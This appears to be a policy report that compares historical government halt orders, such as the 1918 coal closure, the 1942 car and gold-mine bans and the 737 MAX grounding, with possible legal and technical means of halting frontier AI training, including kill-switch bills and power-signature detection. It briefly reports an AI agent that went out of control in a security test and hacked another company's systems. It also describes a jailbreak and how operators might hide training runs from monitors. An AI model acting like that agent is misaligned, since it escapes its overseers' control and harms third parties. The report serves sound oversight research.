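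Stopping every competitor at once removes one reason to cheat, which probably helped in 1942. But Peach Bottom's owner and Waymo stopped while their rivals kept operating. South African gold mines also kept operating after the American mines closed, but this mattered less than it would in most industries because the U.S. government bought gold at a fixed price, so no mine could lose its customers to another. Competition also gives halted firms a reason to complain without leading them to disobey. For example, the Pennsylvania furniture shop that lost sales to Walmart went to court.

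A known end date predicts even less. Factories obeyed the five-day closure in 1918 knowing that it would end on 22 January, but the MAX, the reactors and the gold mines also stopped, for as long as officials thought necessary. Tesla defied an order that was due to expire within three weeks, while the county was already discussing an earlier reopening. A firm that expects to reopen soon loses little by waiting, but it may also reason that prosecutors won't bother with conduct that will soon be legal.

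### Disasters, and what people would have done anyway

Disasters help explain why officials issue halt orders, but they explain less about whether firms obey them. The reactor owners shut down in March 1979 over the risk of an earthquake, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island. Tesla and Manke reopened in defiance of orders during a pandemic.

A disaster also makes obedience hard to measure, because frightened people change their behaviour without an order. The best evidence on this comes from *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020), which used location data from almost 45 million mobile phones to count customers' visits to 2.25 million American businesses in 110 industries. Visits fell by about 60 per cent between the start of March and the middle of May 2020.

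Comparing each business with itself before and after its county told people to stay at home suggested that the orders cut visits by about half. But the orders came when infections were rising, so this comparison mixed the effect of the law with the effect of fear. A second comparison looked at businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone (an area where people live and work) but in counties with different rules. For instance, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just over the border in Iowa, never had one. The estimated effect shrank to a little over 7 per cent, so the orders explained only about 7 points of the 60-point fall in visits.

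Other patterns in the data also suggest that fear reduced visits. Visits began falling before most of the orders took effect, and they fell more where more people had died. Customers shifted from the busiest shops in each industry to quieter ones. When some places lifted their orders, visits recovered by about 5 per cent. Goolsbee and Syverson later repeated the test with newer data in *Research update drivers of economic decline*. They estimated that visits rose 7.7 per cent where states lifted orders in the summer and fell 8.9 per cent where states brought restrictions back that winter. They left Wisconsin out of the second group because its supreme court had struck down the original order and they could not tell whether the new rules were binding.

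The 7 per cent is not a compliance rate, because it averages over all kinds of business, including grocers who gained customers when restaurants closed. The orders moved trade from "non-essential" to "essential" businesses, so they affected the firms they targeted much more than the average suggests. An order may also have frightened people in the neighbouring county, which would make the comparison understate its effect. The figure also measures visits rather than sales, and people may have shopped less often but bought more each time.

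The study also left out factories, where customer counts don't measure output. Chicago Booth, Goolsbee's business school, reports that the researchers concede this and that Syverson does not think the results show that lockdowns were ineffective. For shops and restaurants, the finding suggests that much of the apparent compliance in spring 2020 cost owners little, because most of their customers had already gone. Tesla was in a similar position that March, when its suppliers were shutting down.

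### War and the black market

Patriotism seems a strong candidate to explain the good compliance with all three wartime halts in the table, although lawbreaking by ordinary businesses was widespread during the same war. From 1942 to 1946 the Office of Price Administration, the rationing agency that cut off Steuart's oil, also set maximum prices for almost all civilian goods. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 259,966 sanctions by the agency between February 1941 and May 1947. It also cites the historian Richard Lingeman's figures that the agency charged one business in fifteen with illegal transactions and warned one in five. The agency had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators for the whole economy.

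Nobody knows how much trade was illegal. *Black Markets during World War II*, a chapter in an online book, cites an estimate that 20 per cent of all meat reached the black market, and gives a figure of 90 per cent for the share of wholesale and slaughterhouse sales made above the legal price. The two figures measure different things, and the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, quoted by the Independent Institute, warned that any such estimate has a wide margin of error.

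Marshall Clinard, a sociologist who had worked for the agency, studied violations by manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers, but not by criminals who stole or forged ration coupons. Some sellers charged too much, while others disguised the overcharge or kept false records. Lane, citing Clinard's book *The Black Market*, reports that these violations had less to do with financial need than with the chance of unusually high profits. Clinard also doubted that many businessmen were ignorant of the rules after the first months. The main weakness of this research is that the agency's records cover only the violations it found, so they partly reflect where its investigators looked.

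Price control differs from a halt because the firm keeps trading. The seller and the buyer of an overpriced steak may both prefer the illegal sale to none, and neither has much reason to report it. A car plant could break a production ban only with the help of thousands of workers and suppliers, any of whom could report it. The black market therefore shows that war alone does not make businesses obey, but not that firms would have defied production bans on the same scale.

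Tighter regulation seems to have reduced evasion of wartime price controls. Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, concluded that British businesses evaded controls less than American ones, mainly because Britain controlled every stage of production, limited the range of products at each stage and spent relatively more on enforcement. However, the comparison covers only two countries, which differed in many other ways during the war.

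In *The Response of the Giant Corporations to Wage and Price Controls*, Rockoff examined court cases against very large American companies and the recollections of former officials. The companies had a good record of compliance, but he thought this depended on other wartime limits on them, including the allocation of materials. That fits the car industry, where a firm needed the government's permission to buy a tyre.

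### Divided governments

Disagreement among authorities may encourage firms to defy a halt, but it did not always lead to defiance. Tesla reopened after the state had declared manufacturing safe enough to resume, and four Michigan sheriffs declined to enforce parts of their governor's orders strictly. In 1918, however, most factories closed the morning after the Senate asked Garfield to delay, and rigs stayed idle after a federal judge blocked the drilling moratorium.

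Whether companies complied may have depended on what the dissenting authority could offer them and what the official behind the halt could still do. The Senate could only make a request, and Garfield controlled the coal. The judge could not protect the drillers from the Interior Department, which still issued their permits. Musk could claim the governor's approval, and the county health officer had no leverage beyond a small fine and an unlikely arrest.

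On this account, defiance needs both a rival authority that offers protection and an official with few other penalties to threaten. This fits the table fairly well, but not Manke, whose licences Michigan could and did suspend. The gold mines are also a poor fit. Homestake had enough supplies to keep digging for years, and thirty senators sided with the owners by 1943, but the mine obeyed. The account rests mainly on Tesla, the case it was drawn from, so testing it would require other examples of defiance.

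### Fear of punishment or belief in the rule

Economists tend to explain obedience by deterrence, which depends on the likelihood of being caught and the severity of the penalty. Others stress legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later, about offences such as speeding and littering. Belief in the authorities' legitimacy predicted people's reported behaviour better than fear of being caught did. The study covered only individuals and minor laws, and it relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour.

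Lane interviewed the managers of twenty-five industrial firms in New England and seven regulators, most of whom thought that firms broke the law for money. Corwin Edwards, a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, told him that weak enforcement encouraged violations by lowering the risk. Lane thought this explanation was incomplete, because firms with the same chance to profit from a violation often behaved differently.

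He then checked the records of 275 New England shoe manufacturers for violations of labour law and of the rules against misleading buyers. Half of the firms that had misled buyers had shrunk over the previous ten to fifteen years, compared with 31 per cent of a random group that had broken neither law. This gap is weak evidence for the economic explanation, because his percentages are consistent with a group of only eight violators and sixteen others, so it could be due to chance. The firms that broke labour law had done slightly better than the law-abiding ones.

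Where a firm was based seemed to matter more. Lane listed the labour violations in eight towns and cities:

| Places | Shoe firms | Firms that broke labour law |
|---|---|---|
| Haverhill, Lynn, Brockton and Boston | 88 | 3 |
| Manchester, Auburn, Lowell and Cambridge | 32 | 12 |

Lane suggested that managers picked up attitudes to the law from the other businessmen they met. He acknowledged that the difference could have several causes, and an active union that filed many complaints could produce the same pattern. He also found that no firm in the sample had broken more than one of these kinds of law, which counts against the idea that some managers simply hate government. In a national sample of 200 firms that broke the main labour law, only 13 did so again. Punishment may have deterred the others, or they may have learned what the law required.

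Some rules have worked with hardly any threat of punishment. Ginsburg, in *The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942*, writes that the government's price schedules of 1941 had no effective sanctions but public opinion gave them "substantial effect". Ginsburg was the price agency's chief lawyer, so he had some interest in saying so. He was also describing the early months, before the black market had grown.

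Belief that the order was legitimate seems to have mattered most in the first days of a halt, as in January 1918, when protests in New York turned into pledges of loyalty. It is also cheaper than inspection. For halts that last months, control over something the firm needs looks more reliable. Belief can also disappear quickly, as Musk's did within six weeks of the first stay-at-home order.

### When obedience did not help

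The gold mines and eastern factories closed as ordered, but the closures produced few copper miners and did little to clear the railways. Those results depended on gold miners choosing the copper mines over better-paid shipyards and on railway managers clearing the tracks, and the orders did not make them do so.

Groundings and reactor shutdowns avoid this problem because most of the benefit comes from stopping. A parked aircraft cannot crash, whatever anyone else does. The benefit of the car ban also depended on the plants starting to make weapons, but the government had contracts ready for them.

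A high rate of compliance is therefore poor evidence that a halt was worth ordering. Tesla's extra week suggests that a breach does not always do much harm.

### The orders that nobody issued

Eleven cases are too few to rank seven predictors by importance, especially when several of the predictors occur together. One agency ordered two of the three wartime halts in the same year. The accounts of compliance are also uneven.

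The cases also overrepresent halts that were large, strange or fought over in court, because people remember those. The War Production Board's *Priorities* (1943), an index of its orders from that June, lists limitation orders over fourteen pages, but the histories discuss only a few of them in detail. By October 1943 violations were routine enough that *War Production Board Compliance Procedure* (Blount, 1943), a law journal article, outlined the standard way of handling them. Tesla is in the table because it defied the order, while thousands of Californian firms that quietly closed are not. Choosing famous cases therefore probably makes defiance look more common than it was.

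Leaving out orders that officials considered and dropped biases the sample the other way. The NRC had a shutdown order ready for Davis-Besse but accepted a later date, which its inspector general blamed on a wish to spare the owner money. In July 1941 Leon Henderson wanted car output halved, but the government settled for a smaller cut after negotiating with the industry. Wisconsin's governor gave up on replacing the closure order that the court had struck down. If officials tend to issue only the orders they expect firms to obey, the compliance rate among issued orders will be higher than it would be across all the halts governments might want.

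These two biases have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either. A better study would draw limitation orders at random from the Board's index and check each one against the suspension orders. That would give a rate of detected violations for several hundred wartime restrictions, though it would still miss the orders that officials never signed.

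## Legal bases for a halt to AI training, compared with the precedents

No American statute in force in December 2026 expressly lets an official order a company to stop an AI training run. To do so, an official would have to stretch a law written for something else, as Garfield did with his power over coal.

### Section 101 of the Defense Production Act

The War Production Board's priorities and allocation powers survive in section 101 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The section lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary to promote the national defence. Wilful violations still carry the penalties Congress set in 1942, with fines capped at $10,000. The government can also seek an injunction, which would matter far more to an AI company than the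 fine.

The terms "materials", "services" and "facilities" in the Defense Production Act cover most of what AI training uses, since chips are materials, rented computing is a service and data centres are facilities. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president would not have to claim that an AI model threatened the armed forces.

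Before using Section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without dislocating that market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Commerce Department's regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority ratings would not secure enough supply for defence, or would severely disrupt the economy. Section 101 is also temporary. Congress has renewed it many times, but the 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025, so a halt ordered under it now would need a later extension to be in force.

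The power to allocate may include a power to forbid, but this is as debatable as it was in 1942. The best evidence that it does is in the Commerce Department's regulations, which provide for a type of allocation order, called a directive, that can require a firm to "stop or reduce production of an item" or to stop using particular materials, services or facilities. The wartime cases also support this reading. Nelson ended car production under the earlier version of this power, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate the gold mine owners even though the Board had wanted their miners more than their machinery.

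However, allocating something normally means deciding who gets it. In 1942, the steel that Detroit could no longer use for cars went into tanks. If officials idled chips because they feared the model being trained on them, nobody else would get the chips. In *Steuart*, Justice Douglas upheld the cut-off of a fuel dealer only because it served the distribution of oil. The 2021 eviction case adds to the difficulty, because the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress.

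The opponents probably have the better argument if the government's only reason is that training is dangerous. The government's case would be stronger if it moved the chips to defence work, much as the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in April 2020 to keep masks from being exported. But officials would then have to have another use for the computing power. Inventing one would be risky, since in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected as contrived the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

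The US government has already applied the Defense Production Act to AI training, through a measure milder than a halt. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Act's section on gathering information about industry to make companies report their largest training runs. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### No licence to suspend

Nobody needs federal permission to train an AI model, so no agency can halt training by suspending an approval, as the FAA and the NRC did. The closest federal arrangement applies to release. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them widely, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Sharing is voluntary, and training is largely over by the time a model is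 ready to share.

Exports do need permission, however. American export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose the closest thing yet to a halt order on a frontier AI company.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)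 is time-stamped about 10:30 that night, so the company complied within roughly five hours.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. Anthropic said that disabling the models for everyone was the only way to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign nationals. An order against one group of users thus led to a halt for all of them, and the government did not have to defend a general ban.

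Officials explained little in public. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards against misuse.

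Anthropic disputed that this justified a withdrawal. It said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

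Anthropic had an interest in this argument, and nearly all the public detail about the evidence comes from the company. Still, a letter that does not explain the danger has the same weakness as the orders that stopped the offshore wind farms, and judges blocked those orders. AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported criticism from outside the company as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

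The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The order covered only the use of two finished models, so Anthropic could have trained a successor while the order was in force. A similar letter about an unfinished model could bar foreign researchers from working on it, which would badly slow a laboratory that employed many of them. But American staff could continue the work, so export controls could disrupt a training run without giving the government a clear power to end it.

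The episode shows that an AI company will obey a federal order within hours, at least when the order concerns a product it can switch off centrally and the penalties are serious. Wilful export violations can carry up to twenty years in prison, while Tesla's managers had faced 90 days. The episode is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to an order to abandon a training run that might have taken months to prepare.

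### Cutting the power

Training uses a great deal of electricity, so cutting off the power looks like the modern version of Garfield's fuel order. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, provides some of the means. It applies to customers that draw 75 megawatts or more, which includes large data centres. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must install equipment that lets their utility disconnect them remotely when a power shortage forces the grid to cut off customers.

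The Texas law is meant to keep power on for other customers, so it does not let a utility disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing. As an emergency approaches, the grid operator can have large customers either reduce their demand or switch to their own backup generators, and a company that chose the generators could go on training. Garfield forbade factories to burn their private coal stocks, but the Texas law has no comparable ban on using private generators.

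Federal emergency powers over electricity mostly let the government require supply rather than cut it off. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order power companies to generate and deliver electricity during an emergency. A president who wanted to deny power to AI companies would probably have to rely on the Defense Production Act, and the meaning of "allocation" in that act is disputed.

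### Data centres on federal land

Suspending federal leases could affect only a few sites. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its properties for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land at five bases that October. But some of the best-known training centres, including the one Elon Musk's xAI runs in Memphis, are on private land.

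The Interior Department halted drilling and wind farms under a statute and rules that apply only to the seabed. An agency's power to halt a data centre on land it leases out would depend mainly on the lease, and the tenant could sue over the contract. The government could avoid this problem by writing a right to suspend training into new leases, but that might lead developers to build elsewhere.

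### The states' police power

A state would also need a statute that authorizes the halt. The public-health laws behind the COVID-19 closures concern disease, and a governor who used them against a data centre would probably lose in court. Disaster laws as broadly worded as Pennsylvania's are a better fit. But the virus was already killing people when Donohue applied Pennsylvania's law to it, and a halt would be much harder to justify if officials merely expected a model to be dangerous.

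States can block new data centres more easily than they can shut down existing ones. A video published with *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) refers to a one-year ban on AI construction by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. Such a ban could delay future training runs but would not stop current ones.

California matters most because 32 of the top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). California's main law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for noncompliance, according to the Governor of California (2025), but this falls well short of a power to stop work.

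A California order would also apply only within the state, as the DMV's order to Waymo did. It could bind a company in San Francisco, but the company may be training its model on computers in Texas.

### Proposals for an explicit power

Several politicians want to replace these improvised powers with an explicit one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had gone out of control during a security test and set off a hack that compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security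 could order a company to use that ability.

On 18 September California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a state agency to report within two months on possible changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models that independent inspectors would test regularly. The order itself created no power to shut anything down. It revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). That bill would have expressly required developers to be able to stop a training run as well as a finished model.

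The recommendations came out on 18 November and went further than the September order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state itself should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Independent testing should cover every stage, starting with training. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

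| Proposal | Status in late November 2026 | Who could order a stop | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July; Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress meets | Department of Homeland Security | A "loss-of-control scenario" |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released on 19 November by three House members | Federal government | A "serious and immediate danger" |
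| California recommendations | Published on 18 November; most would need legislation | State of California | An emergency |

None of these is law. Lieu's chances may have improved since July, because House Democrats have chosen him to chair their caucus (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Whether officials could halt a training run would depend heavily on the triggers. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, Reuters, 2026) describes a loss-of-control scenario under the House bill as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A model can do that during training, so the bill might cover some runs. But it would not clearly cover a run that was going as planned, even if officials feared the result. California's cap on recursive self-improvement is closer to a power over training itself, though it would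 apply to only one way of training.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, argues that neither California nor the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have specified what evidence would count as an emergency. The NRC had the same gap at Davis-Besse, and legislators could avoid it in AI legislation by settling in advance who has to prove what. The commentary also warns that a shutdown power is worth little if nobody has tested the procedure. Lieu's bill and California's recommendations are both meant to address this by making developers prepare for a shutdown.

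A statute expressly authorizing a halt would remove the objection that defeated the CDC's eviction ban, but companies could still raise constitutional arguments. They could claim that writing and training a model is expression protected by the First Amendment. They could demand a prompt hearing under the Fifth Amendment, though *Hodel* allows the hearing to come after the halt. They could also seek compensation for a taking, though the gold mine owners lost on that claim. If a state ordered the halt, they could argue that it was regulating commerce beyond its borders.

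## How stopping AI training differs from stopping a factory, mine or aircraft

Even with a clear legal power to halt AI training, officials would have to find the training run, tell it apart from the company's other computing and check that it stayed stopped. Some of this would be easier than closing a factory or mine, and some much harder.

### Stopping without damage

A company ordered to stop training an AI model could resume later from a saved copy and would lose a few hours' work at most, whereas a gold mine deteriorates while it is shut. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, thousands of chips process a batch of data, share their results and slightly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Chips often fail at this scale, so developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and restart from it after a fault.

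Because a training run can be saved and resumed, a halt is easier to obey but also easier to break. An AI company could restart a saved run within hours, whereas no carmaker could have restarted a dismantled production line that quickly. Officials could not lock the run away either. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the parameters of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

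A halt is also far easier to enforce before a training run ends than afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to stop the development of the most advanced AI. He notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, a company could not prove that it had deleted every copy. The FAA could still ground every MAX after a second crash, because aircraft can't be copied as easily as model files.

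### Few companies and very large sites

Few companies can afford the largest training runs. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. That is fewer firms than the War Production Board had to watch in the car industry.

The largest AI data centers are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest as the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. The next two were SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and estimates their size partly from their cooling equipment.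 Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find, and together they may use a lot of power.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so officials could also give the order to the companies that own them. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as ready for regulators to use now. Anthropic rents one of its data centres from SpaceXAI, a competitor that would have little reason to help it break an order. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, so officials would not have this independent check on them.

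### Telling training from other work

A data centre would still be busy under a ban on training, unlike a closed car plant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users. Most of the research half goes on experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and the figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The run that officials most wanted to stop might therefore use about a twentieth of OpenAI's computing.

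Power use is one way to distinguish AI training from serving users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that training keeps chips near full power for days or months, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. In each training step, chips also draw more power while they calculate and less while they share results. This cycle takes about a second, and a meter on a site's power cable can detect it.

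Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a detector that tracks the cycle in a training run's power use as it speeds up and slows down. It caught at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. An operator trying to hide a run could do so in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings. But the detector caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day, and in small-scale tests hiding a run required roughly twice the computing or more.

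The results are promising, but they come from simulated data centres in which one job used nine-tenths of the power. At a real site that divides its chips among many jobs, the signal from any one run would be weaker. The detector can also be set off by other work with a regular cycle, and because it detects training in general, it could not tell a forbidden run from a permitted one of similar size.

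Inspectors would therefore need to see what the chips were running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded the tools a halt would need. It rated visits to data centres as ready to use, but controls built into the chips as low in readiness, meaning that no working prototypes existed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, then another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for policing AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors.

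Some of the people needed to check a halt to AI training may soon be in place. On 3 December 2026, President Trump's AI task force and the leading companies agreed on a 31 December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The agreement is not binding, but auditors who already knew a company's systems could check a halt much sooner than inspectors who arrived with the order.

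Most of this technical work concerns treaties, under which one government has to convince another that it has no secret data centres. A domestic order to one company needs less proof, because the company's chips appear in its landlords' records and hundreds of employees would know if the training run continued.

### Where to draw the line

An order that leaves chips running needs a rule about what they may do. The usual proposal is to regulate training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for the same institute, that would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft sets the upper limit low, at about a quarter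 of the operations used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to complete a training run of the forbidden size, but 100,000 would need less than six hours. Weekly inspections of a large site could easily miss a forbidden run, so somebody would have to monitor the site continuously.

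A limit like this is closer to a wartime quota than to a production ban. A data centre that exceeded it would be as hard to spot from the street as the washing-machine maker that exceeded its quota.

The right limit on computing also changes as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over a 30-day halt, the computing needed would fall by between 9 and 29 per cent, which officials could probably ignore. Over two years it would fall by a factor of at least nine, so a limit that was safe at the start might no longer be safe.

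Officials could name one training run and forbid the company to continue it. That order would be simple to write and check, but the company could start a similar run under another name. It could also keep improving its finished models with smaller amounts of extra training.

### Research on eight chips

Research is harder to halt than training because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two 2024 models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. Some AI researchers might therefore be able to keep working in a spare room after a halt, which carmakers could not do in 1942.

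However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need big, visible computers to find out which are worth using. The field also depends on a small number of people, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but admits that this is speculative. The estimate also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems take over most of it, as the leading companies intend, inspectors would have to watch software that anyone can copy.

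Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews and automated reviews of a company's code. Another is to station full-time inspectors at AI companies, as the NRC has done at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Inspectors don't guarantee compliance, since Peach Bottom had them while its operators slept on duty. A halt of a few weeks could work without most of these checks, but Barnett thinks governments would need to limit research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

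### Work that moves abroad

Unlike a gold mine, AI training can move abroad, since a company in California can rent and use chips overseas. Moving a very large run at short notice would still be difficult, because chips are scarce and most of the big sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. An order could also cover the company's computing in any country. Over several years, though, investors, researchers and chips could leave the country. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap could reflect more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

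Foreign companies that never moved anything would gain more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a rough check because the best are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In hacking skills the gap was six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven.

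The measured gap between American and Chinese AI covers only released models, so Chinese companies may be closer than it suggests, or American companies may have better unreleased models. Catching up with a stationary leader is easier than overtaking it, particularly if the followers have been learning from the leader's models. Still, foreign AI companies that caught up could win customers from the halted companies, which South African gold mines could not do when the US government ordered American gold mines to close in 1942.

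### Crashes and forecasts

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. An order to stop a training run might come before the model had harmed anyone, because the aim would be to prevent the model from being built. The order would therefore depend on a forecast of harm, which the company would dispute.

There is a precedent for halting industrial activity because of a forecast. In 1979 the NRC shut reactors over an earthquake that it thought very unlikely to happen within months. Supporters of a halt on AI cite much higher probabilities of harm. Scher and colleagues point to a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. They argue that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk.

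But the survey collected opinions about all future AI, and an official would have to justify stopping one particular training run. The NRC could point to a known error in a calculation, but there is no agreed method for calculating how dangerous an unfinished model will be. In this respect an AI halt looks more like Davis-Besse, where the evidence was indirect and the owner negotiated a delay. Officials would have a stronger case if the company's previous model had already caused harm, or if the unfinished one had done something alarming in tests.

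The halts also differ in purpose. In 1918 and 1942 the government could tell people that their sacrifice would supply coal for ships or tanks for the battlefield. A halt on AI training, like an aircraft grounding, would only need to stop a dangerous activity. But grounding the MAX made its passengers safer whatever other manufacturers did. If the fear is that any company might build an uncontrollable model, stopping one company only delays the danger, and people would have a patriotic reason to oppose the halt.

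### Billions a month

The government put the gold mine owners' claims at $30 million to $60 million, or perhaps $350 million to $700 million at today's prices. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about $3.3 billion every 30 days.

How much of that a halt would leave idle depends on what the halt covered. The table's figures are rough because they assume that Anthropic still divides its computing as it did in 2025, when it spent about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI's estimate from press reports. They also assume that final runs make up the same share of research as at OpenAI, 9.6 per cent.

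| What a 30-day order stops | Share of all computing | Value of the idle computing |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | 6% | $190 million |
| All training and research | 60% | $2 billion |
| Everything, including service to customers | 100% | $3.3 billion |

The last kind of order would also cost the company its sales. In May, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year (Fortune, 2026), or nearly $4 billion every 30 days.

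Halting a training run might cost an AI company very little at first. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so the company could use the chips from the halted run to serve more customers. The carmakers also had other work for their plants, but they needed months to convert the plants. The AI company's main loss would be the delay to its next model, which would be hard to value in court.

### A 30-day order to one company

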